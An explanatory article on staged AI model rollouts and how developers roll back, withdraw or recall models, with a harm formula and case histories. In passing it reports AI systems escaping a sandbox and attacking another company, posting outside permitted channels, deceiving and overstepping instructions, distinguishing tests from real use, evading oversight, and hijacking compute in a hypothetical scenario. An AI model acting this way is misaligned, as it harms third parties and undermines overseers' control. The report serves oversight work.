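# Staged AI rollouts and the ability to withdraw a model

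## What a staged rollout is and what it means to reverse one

A staged rollout is the release of an AI model in steps, each reaching more people, tasks or systems than the last, with a decision before each step on whether to continue. A developer might give a new model to its own staff for a few weeks, then to some outside testers, then to paying customers and finally to everyone. Software companies released products this way long before they sold AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release of the most capable AI models among the strategies that may suit different levels of risk. It also cites a 2025 European Commission framework under which companies must give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment.

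The usual argument for staging is that a fault will show up while few people have the model, and that the developer can then respond. The developer's options depend a good deal on where the model physically is.

### Models, weights and APIs

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples well enough. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and the necessary hardware can run the model and alter it.

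Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At its original precision, the model needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips. With the weights rounded to a lower precision, it can run on eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000. Many companies and universities could afford that, though few households would spend it.

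Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone may download the weights. The alternative is to serve a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another, here over a network. The customer's text goes to computers that the developer or a contracted host controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. ChatGPT works this way too, though people use it through a chat window. The difference matters for staging because a developer can watch how people use a model on its own computers, but can see little or nothing of what happens to a copy on someone else's.

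### How a new version reaches its users

A staged rollout starts inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes a definition of internal models as systems that only employees, and perhaps a few outside experts, can access. Staff may use such a model for research, legal work or personnel matters, and some internal models are never released outside the company.

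The new version typically goes next to a small outside test group, and then to a percentage of traffic. Engineers call this last stage a canary release, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. All requests go to the same address, where a router sends perhaps one in a hundred to the new version and the rest to the old one. If the new version does worse, the router stops sending it requests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automating that judgement. Engineers set acceptance criteria in advance, along with triggers that bring the old version back, such as an alert for leaked data or an abnormal pattern in the model's use of software tools.

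Companies then release the model to everyone, often one customer tier at a time and sometimes very quickly. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, paying users got it that day and users of the Free and Go plans were due to get it the next, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT*. No standard sets how long a stage should last. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

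### GPT-2 and the change in meaning

The term "staged release" entered AI with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was new, and OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. So OpenAI withheld the full model and published the weights of a much smaller version, which had 124 million.

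At that point OpenAI had announced no plan to publish the rest. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" in an update that May, when it published a version with 355 million weights. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's earlier stance. A version with 774 million weights followed in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

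*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between releases. OpenAI monitored online forums where people discussed disinformation and abuse, and found talk of misusing GPT-2 but little sign that anyone was doing it. Four outside institutions studied the larger versions before the public had them, and OpenAI considered their results when deciding what to release. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, which scored 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI published anyway because it had seen no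 strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Each decision in this process was about what to release next. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might still change its plan for the largest one. OpenAI could therefore have held back the largest model, but it could not have withdrawn the one already released, because nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them. OpenAI also did not control the pace alone, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

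Today the term mostly refers to a different practice, in which a developer keeps one model on its own computers and gradually lets more people use it. Some releases have mixed the two practices. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

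GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example of the newer kind of staged rollout. OpenAI judged it able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations had access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out a slower release for the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, starting with a small group of testers and later extending to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI kept Astra's weights and restricted both who could use the model and which abilities they got, whereas with GPT-2 it had held back ability but let anyone download what it published.

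### What a stage is for

Each stage of a rollout should reveal faults that testing missed and limit how many people those faults reach before they are found.

Developers have good reason to expect that testing will miss some problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Real use is then the first reliable test, so a developer will want to start on a small scale.

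But a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault turns up independently with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it, and the developer needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The fault would occur about three times in those 30,000 conversations, compared with some 10,000 times in a hundred million conversations after a full release. The trial is very useful if someone recognises the fault on one of those three occasions, but much less useful if the fault looks like normal behaviour or does its damage slowly. The one-day gap in the ChatGPT rollout could expose a crash, but was unlikely to expose a harm that takes a month to build up. Faults may also be getting harder to recognise. Axios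 reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight.

It also matters who is in the trial. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers with full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it would watch how the model performed among them and widen access once it was confident. Choosing trustworthy testers keeps the risk down but leaves out attackers, so a stage without incidents among defenders is only weak evidence about misuse. A random slice of traffic provides better evidence because it resembles the whole customer base, including people who might misuse the model.

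*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises a related worry that testers may withhold unflattering results for fear of losing early access. It proposes that a neutral board choose the testers instead of the developer. Such a board would help testers be candid and help the trial cover a wider range of uses, but it would not make a small trial larger.

### Three things that people call reversal

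If a stage of the rollout reveals a fault, "reversing" the rollout can mean stopping further use of the model, restoring the previous version, or undoing what the model has already done. A developer may succeed at one of these and fail at another.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that stopping a model's use does not always undo its effects. Models that the company was testing got out of their sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. One of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI has since deactivated it, which stopped further use. But the company did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Forlini, and Hugging Face still had to deal with the attack. It turned to an open Chinese model for help because Anthropic's models refused. The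 unreleased model had no customers, so its exposure would be close to zero if measured only in users. The definition of exposure therefore has to include systems as well as people.

Three terms keep the possible responses apart:

- **Rollback** is replacing a deployed model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.
- **Withdrawal** is ending access to a model, whether or not another takes its place.
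- **Recall** is getting back or disabling copies that are already in other people's hands.

A complete rollback includes withdrawing the newer version, but a withdrawal may leave users without a replacement. Halting a rollout is none of these, because everyone who already has the model keeps it. No term on the list covers undoing the model's effects.

Rollback keeps a working service available to users, but it assumes that the earlier version is safer. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is weaker at hacking but was also less restrained in OpenAI's tests. In an evaluation of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Rolling Astra back to Sol would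 reduce the maximum harm someone could do by misusing the model, but it would also give users a model that behaved worse in these tests.

Recall is a different task because it depends on other people. In the GPT-2 partnerships of 2019, some partners used the larger versions through what Solaiman and colleagues called a secure sampling interface, which let them generate text without holding the model. OpenAI only had to close the interface to end that access. Partners could also receive the model itself, under a licence that either party could terminate with 30 days' written notice. Ending the licence would have taken away the right to use the weights, but the file would have stayed on the partner's machines until someone there deleted it. OpenAI knew that sharing copies with more partners also raised the risk of a hack or leak that would put the model out early.

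## The argument that staging protects only if a model can be withdrawn

Developers usually defend staged rollouts by pointing to what they could do if a stage went badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, makes the case that tests before release need to go together with close monitoring and an ability to pause or roll back. A stronger version of this view holds that staging protects people only if the developer can withdraw the model. The argument for it has five premises:

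1. Tests before release miss some faults.
2. A small stage reveals some of the faults that the tests missed.
3. The developer notices them.
4. The developer can then end the exposure.
5. Ending the exposure ends most of the harm.

When all five hold, a fault reaches few people and stops soon after someone finds it. If one is false, the consequences depend a lot on which one.

### What goes wrong when a premise is false

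Staging is needed because no developer's tests catch every fault. OpenAI wrote that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, and that evaluations designed for short tasks may miss what a model does over hours or days. If tests did catch every fault, the developer would repair the model before anyone used it, and a slow release would only keep a good product from people.

If a stage misses a fault because the trial is too small or has the wrong testers, it only delays the harm until the developer widens access on schedule and the fault takes effect at full scale. The harm could even be greater than it would have been without the stage, if customers see no problems in the trial and so trust the model with more important work.

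A fault can also occur during a stage without the developer noticing. OpenAI points out that many safety controls check one action at a time. But a long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and together produce something nobody would have approved. A monitor that checks single actions would miss this, even though the logs would contain all the evidence.

If the developer notices the fault but cannot withdraw the model, everyone in the stage keeps a model the developer knows is faulty. The discovery can still help people who do not have the model yet.

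Finally, harm may continue after the exposure ends. In one incident from OpenAI's account, its model found a better method for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model posted the method on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although its instructions were to report only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Spreading a useful training method does no damage, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained someone's medical records.

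### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula helps to compare what the premises are worth:

expected harm = *n* × *p* × *h* × (*T* + *rL*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks the model does each day, *p* is the rate of harmful events per task, and *h* is the harm per event. *T* is the response time in days, from the start of the fault until the developer acts to end it. A share *r* of the daily harm may continue for another *L* days after that.

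Staging lowers *n*, better tests lower *p*, quicker detection lowers *T*, and withdrawal lowers *r*. If a developer cannot end the exposure at all, *r* is 1 and the harm continues until people stop using the model for their own reasons.

Suppose a model at full release does 100 million tasks a day and causes a harmful event in one task out of 100,000, or 1,000 events a day. The developer takes four days to respond. If it can then withdraw the model completely, a full release causes 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 events, while a first stage of 1% causes 10 a day, for a total of 40. If the developer cannot withdraw the model after the 1% stage, and people use it for another year, the total is 10 × (4 + 365) = 3,690.

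| | Developer can withdraw the model | Developer cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 4,000 events | 369,000 events |
| 1% stage, with no further release | 40 events | 3,690 events |

A small stage that the developer cannot withdraw therefore does almost as much harm as a full release that can be withdrawn. The stage does less harm only if it covers less than *T*/(*T* + *L*) of all tasks, which here is 4/369, or about 1.1%. A 5% stage would cause 18,450 events.

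Even a small fraction of the harm matters if it continues after withdrawal. If harm continues at a tenth of its earlier rate for a year after the developer withdraws the model from the 1% stage, the total is 405 events instead of 40. Even an *r* of 1.1% doubles the total, because 1.1% of a year's harm equals four days' harm, which is as much as occurred before the withdrawal. The faster a developer responds, the larger the share of the total harm that comes after the withdrawal.

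The example assumes the same response time in every case, although a fault that occurs ten times a day usually takes longer to notice than one that occurs a thousand times a day. Even so, the response in the 1% stage could take 400 days before the harm matched that of a full release withdrawn in four. The example also assumes a steady rate of harm, which is more doubtful because attackers who find a weakness tell each other about it. The release may also grow beyond 1% if people can copy the model and pass it on.

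Adding up events also makes little sense when a single one would be a catastrophe, since withdrawing the model after the first would be too late. Withdrawal can still help if a warning sign comes first. Suppose a catastrophe happens on average once in a billion tasks, and the developer sees a warning sign and withdraws the model four days after release. The chance of a catastrophe by then is about 33% in a full release and 0.4% in a 1% stage. If the developer cannot withdraw the model and the 1% stage runs for a year, the chance is about 31%.

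### Whether "only" is too strong

The right-hand column of the table gives a reason to doubt that staging protects only if a model can be withdrawn. In that column, the developer can't withdraw the model after either release, yet the full release causes a hundred times as many events as the staged one. Staging protects everyone the model has not reached, as long as the developer learns about the fault and decides not to expand the release, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-2.

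This protection is less secure than the table suggests, because the total is 3,690 only if the stage reveals the fault. Suppose it does so 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, a faulty model goes to everybody and the developer cannot withdraw it, which raises the expected total to about 40,000. If the developer can withdraw the model, the same chance of a miss raises the expected total only from 40 to 440. Staging without withdrawal would have to reveal the fault about 99.9% of the time to do as well as a full release with withdrawal.

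The argument is more accurate if limited to people inside the stage, whom staging protects only if the developer can withdraw the model. Staging also protects people outside the stage if the developer can withhold the next step. The two groups can have quite different interests. A developer might reasonably accept some irreversible harm to a few testers to spare millions of customers, but the testers should at least know this.

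OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and used the time to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. According to OpenAI, it held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place. These measures could not undo the attack on Hugging Face, but they may have prevented a similar one on another company.

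### Option value

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, about developing wilderness rather than releasing AI models. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, considered irreversible decisions with uncertain consequences. People who leave a valley wild can still build on it next year, but building on it permanently destroys the wilderness. If they expect to learn more about what the wild valley is worth, they therefore have an extra reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher's result holds even for people who don't dislike risk, because new information is useful only to someone who can still act on it.

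Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Waiting only wastes time if there is nothing to learn, and one might as well try a step that is easy to reverse.

For example, suppose a developer thinks a model has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case releasing it is worth 100 units to the world, and a 10% chance of having a fault that would do 500 units of harm. If nobody can reverse the release, the expected value of releasing now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If waiting loses 10 units of value, a developer that waits, learns nothing and then releases the model can expect 40 − 10 = 30. One that finds out whether the model is faulty, and releases it only if it is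 sound, can expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. The quasi-option value is the difference, 80 − 30 = 50.

Suppose instead that the developer can withdraw a faulty model after it has done only 5 units of damage. Releasing at once is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 5 = 89.5. This is better than waiting, so reliable withdrawal removes most of the reason to wait.

A staged rollout differs from the wilderness case because developers learn much of what they know about a model by letting people use it. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, information arrives over time whether or not anyone builds. A developer that simply waited might learn little, so a small irreversible step can be worth taking for the information it brings. The developer can also choose the size of that step. Michael Hanemann's 1989 paper *Information and the concept of option value* found that some conclusions about option value need modifying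 when people can choose among many levels of development instead of all or nothing. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning is therefore a good argument against irreversibly releasing a model to everyone at once, but it does not settle whether to start with 1% of users or none.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against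 the unauthorised behaviour.

Withholding the model was much simpler than withdrawing it would have been, because no customer had to give anything up and the fault could not harm the public while OpenAI responded. The decision also left OpenAI free to change its mind. NPR called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release, and at the time either could have proved right. OpenAI later offered a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safety tests appear in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the September announcement. Had OpenAI released GPT-6.1 and withdrawn it four days later, it could still have offered the newer version in November, but it could not have undone whatever GPT-6.1 did in that time.

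Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, shows what a developer can gain from delaying a model even if it later releases it. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The delay of about a month gave OpenAI time to assign Astra the "critical" rating and limit access to its cyber features before the public release.

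Withholding cannot replace withdrawal, however, because it works only on faults found before release. It also leaves the developer's own staff and systems exposed. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which the British government's AI Security Institute describes the safety practices it thinks most urgent, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Jain made a similar point about GPT-6.1 when she said OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

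### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

An earlier case at OpenAI supports the argument for withdrawal more directly. The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and in the spring of 2026 it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored it. The model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

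During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions in long sessions. It then trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions, and that can pause the session and alert the user. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported in July, several weeks later, that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

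The replay is modest evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and a model does not always misbehave in the same way twice, so the improvement could partly be luck. The case is better evidence that being able to pause was useful. If OpenAI had discovered these faults after a public release, it would have had to investigate them while customers kept using the model, or cut the customers off. Because the model was only in internal use, OpenAI could stop it without asking anyone outside the company.

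The possibility of restoring access probably helped as well. A developer that expects a withdrawal to be permanent will want strong evidence before it acts, and gathering that evidence takes time. If it can pause access for a few weeks and then resume, it can act on a suspicion. This shortens *T* in the formula, so being able to withdraw a model temporarily may reduce harm before the withdrawal as well as after it.

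### Faults that nobody notices

Withdrawal doesn't help against a fault while it stays hidden, because the developer has no reason to withdraw the model. But hidden faults are a bigger problem for staging than for withdrawal.

Suppose the 1% stage in the example lasts a week and nobody notices the 70 harmful events in it. The developer then releases the model to everyone, and someone discovers the fault 100 days after the rollout began. By then there have been about 93,000 harmful events, compared with 100,000 if the developer had skipped the stage, so staging has prevented 7% of the harm. Withdrawing the model at that point would still prevent 1,000 events a day, or 365,000 over the following year. Withdrawal prevents further harm whenever the fault is discovered, but the stage could have prevented much more only if someone had noticed the fault before it ended.

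The objection implies that developers should put more effort into noticing problems. Outsiders could help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces. It recommends that developers give independent assessors access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating problems. Chief executives of leading AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments.

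An embedded assessor might catch a fault that the developer had overlooked or preferred not to see. The escalation procedures would matter more for withdrawal than the reports, because the reports are three months apart and a fault that causes 1,000 events a day would cause about 90,000 in that time.

### Easy withdrawal as a reason to release early

If withdrawing a model is easy, developers may be tempted to release it sooner and test it less. Some of this would be sensible. In the option-value example, being able to withdraw the model made immediate release better than waiting. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from iterative deployment among the company's core principles, and a developer that learns by deploying will want to deploy early.

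The danger is that a developer will overestimate its ability to withdraw a model. Immediate release was the better choice in the example because a faulty model would do only 5 units of damage. It would be the worse choice if the total damage, before and after withdrawal, exceeded 100 units. A developer may also misjudge this because it collects the revenue from an early release while other people suffer much of the harm.

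The formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra carelessness would cancel the benefit of withdrawal. With a 1% stage, withdrawal cut the harm from 3,690 events to 40, or about 92-fold. If the developer responded by testing less, the rate of harmful events would have to rise to roughly one in 1,100 tasks, a very large decline in quality, before people were worse off than without withdrawal. Skipping the stage is a more realistic temptation, and it would cancel the benefit by itself. The total would then be 4,000 events, slightly more than the 3,690 caused by a developer that kept to a 1% stage because it knew it could not withdraw the model.

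One remedy is to set a bar for release that does not depend on how easily the developer could withdraw the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject them. The people under commercial pressure to release a model therefore help decide whether it has met the bar.

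A legal minimum for testing would leave developers less discretion. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let a developer use one version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

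Making a model easier to withdraw would not shorten this wait. But the rule would also delay ordinary internal use, which is how OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model. Under the rule, OpenAI would have found those faults later, unless the tests during the wait were much more like real work than the tests that had missed them.

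## How a model served by its developer is withdrawn

Withdrawal is most practical for a model served through an API, because the developer and its hosts normally hold the only copies. But a rollback involves changing names, servers and unfinished work, and some of these changes take much longer than others.

### A rollback step by step

A customer's program names a model in each API request. This name is often an alias, which the developer can point to different versions over time. In OpenAI's API, for example, the alias gpt-4o has pointed to dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. To begin a rollback, an engineer points the alias to the earlier version, and within seconds new requests go to servers that run it.

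If too few servers have the earlier version loaded, engineers have to convert other servers. They stop sending requests to a server, wait for it to finish its current answers, and copy the old weights from storage into the memory of its graphics chips. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up at least 810 gigabytes, so a server that reads two gigabytes a second needs almost seven minutes to load it. Engineers also have to restore the settings and safety filters used with the old weights, and should test the result before customers use it.

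Conversations already under way can usually move to the earlier version. A chat service typically sends the model the whole conversation with every new message, so the earlier version can read what the withdrawn one wrote and continue. But some services use "sticky" routing, which sends follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how sticky routing kept some users of its model Claude on the wrong servers during a fault that August and September. In a rollback, it could leave people talking to the withdrawn model until they started a new conversation or the developer moved them.

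### Why it can take hours

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The full rollback took around 24 hours because, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

A shortage of spare servers can cause much of the delay in a rollback. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers, all running the new version, and needs 950 of them at the busiest time of day, so engineers can switch only 50 at a time back to the old version. If each batch takes half an hour to empty, load and check, the rollback takes 20 batches, or ten hours. At night, when 600 servers might be enough, engineers could switch 400 at a time and finish in an hour and a half. A second set of 1,000 servers with the old version already loaded would make the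 rollback almost immediate, but would double the hardware.

Developers may have little spare computing capacity. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had suffered a series of outages as usage surged, and had capped use at peak hours. A company that is already limiting use will find it hard to keep an old model running in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

Engineers also have good reason not to roll back a model everywhere at once, because a rollback is itself a change to a live system. In June 2025, a change to Google's usage quotas caused a worldwide outage of its cloud services. According to Google's incident report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the new data reached every region within seconds, and blank fields in it sent the program that read them into a loop of crashes. Google had rolled that program out region by region from May 29, but the faulty code ran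 only after a particular kind of policy change, which, according to the report, nobody made during the rollout.

Customers' software can slow a rollback further. A company may have written its prompts to suit the new version, or may rely on a feature the old one lacks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the substitute has a smaller window, prompts that exceed it will fail. The developer can warn such customers and move them last, but they will be using the faulty model until then.

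These delays matter much less if the developer is willing to leave customers without a model for a while. It can refuse all requests first and restore the old version once that version is ready. Withdrawal can therefore be much faster than rollback.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

Before rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. This was a quick, partial fix, and the faulty weights stayed in use until the rollback replaced them.

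O'Brien, Ee and Williams, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, group the available corrections into five kinds. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume the developer has built the controls in advance.

| Correction | Examples | Speed | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account; serve only approved customers | Minutes | The full model, for everyone still allowed in |
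| Limits on rate | Allow fewer prompts per hour, or fewer users | Minutes | The full model, at lower volume |
| Limits on features | Filter outputs; shorten the context window; retrain the model to avoid a topic | Minutes for an existing setting; days or weeks for retraining | The model's other abilities, and any harmful output that the filter misses |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools | Minutes for tools; longer for a ban that requires checks on customers | The model in permitted uses, and among customers who ignore the ban |
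| Shutdown | Take the model off the market; cut the power; destroy the weights | Minutes on the developer's own computers | Copies elsewhere |

In the formula for expected harm, a rate limit lowers *n*, the number of tasks per day, and a filter lowers *p*, the rate of harmful events. Cutting everyone to a tenth of their usual prompts would reduce the harm from a random fault by about 90% while the developer investigates, but it would do little against an attacker who needs only one good answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that retraining a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability, so someone may find a way to bring it back.

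Partial corrections also depend on understanding the fault. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model working on one customer's task hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. So many answers are unsatisfactory that an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers. About 15% of those customers' requests still get unrelated answers. The security team concludes that a hack has occurred but does not know its cause, so it shuts the model down. In another scenario, a company considers keeping approved customers connected during an attack, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Although hypothetical, these cases are a good argument for starting with a shutdown when the cause is unknown and the possible harm is severe.

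### What developers promise

Developers' published policies cover releasing a model in more detail than withdrawing one. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found significant room for further commitments on monitoring after release and incident response.

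OpenAI has since filled part of this gap with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework describes an incident response plan for AI safety. Under the plan, staff assess how severe an incident is, and response teams investigate it and act to contain it if necessary. The framework sets no response time, however, and does not mention rolling back or withdrawing a model. The internal plan may cover these points, but customers have not seen it and so cannot rely on it.

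OpenAI is more specific about its unreleased models. Its *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, but the system covers research work, not the service that customers use. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Customers cannot learn from these reviews how quickly OpenAI could reverse a release.

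METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies all cover, among other things, the security of model weights and safeguards on deployed models. Withdrawal depends on weight security because a developer can switch off only the copies it controls.

### Customers who have fixed a version

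Many customers request a dated version by its full name so that their software keeps behaving the same way. Moving the alias doesn't change which model they get, so the developer must also disable the dated name, which makes their requests fail, or redirect it to a version they may never have tested.

Choosing a fixed version can also protect customers, because those who stayed on the earlier version never received the faulty one and need no rollback. Customers who adopted the new version by name are at risk, but there should be few of them early in a rollout. A developer could limit this risk further by offering the new version only through an alias until it has been in use for some time.

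### Copies that partners host

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI as well as its own API, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the service runs on three hardware platforms. A correction may have to be made separately on each of these systems. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic corrected its routing on September 4, but the correction was not complete on Vertex AI until September 16 and on Bedrock until September 18, according to the timeline at FAUN.dev, a site for software developers. Anthropic might have moved faster if the fault had been dangerous, but some users remain exposed until every host has made the change.

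Some partners run a model where the developer cannot reach it. The Pentagon, which had Claude on its classified networks, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over military uses. In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its models and could not see them once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in stressing this because it was fighting a designation meant to guard against sabotage, as Newsday reported. But the claim is plausible because a classified network is isolated from outside computers.

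In that case, only the customer and its contractors could remove the model. A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude there, said that swapping models was simple, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff would have to disconnect Claude from each system separately and that any replacement would need security approval. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, estimated that the work would take three months or more, partly because operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models. The Pentagon allowed itself six months because it was removing Claude over a contract dispute. It could presumably have switched Claude off sooner if the model had been dangerous, but it would then have lost the use of the systems built around it.

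O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of everyone who has the weights and require partners to carry out corrections. A contract with this requirement gives the developer a right to demand withdrawal, but the partner still has to act. If the developer is slow, a partner that is a cloud company can stop the model on its own machines.

### Copies on users' devices

Some models are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, as Google's Gemini Nano does on certain Android phones. To replace one, a developer sends an update, but a device that is offline or has updates switched off will keep running the old model. A technically skilled owner may also have copied the weights.

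The devices that miss the update contribute to *r*, the share of harm that continues after a withdrawal. Even a small *r* can double the total harm. A developer can lower *r* by making the model check for permission before it runs, but the model then stops working without a connection. The check would not stop someone who had extracted the weights and ran them with other software.

### Agents in the middle of a task

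An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as editing files or sending messages. Each action usually requires a new request to the model, so the developer can cut the agent off between actions, but this may leave the work half finished. For example, an agent moving a company's records to a new database might have deleted some of the old ones before copying the rest.

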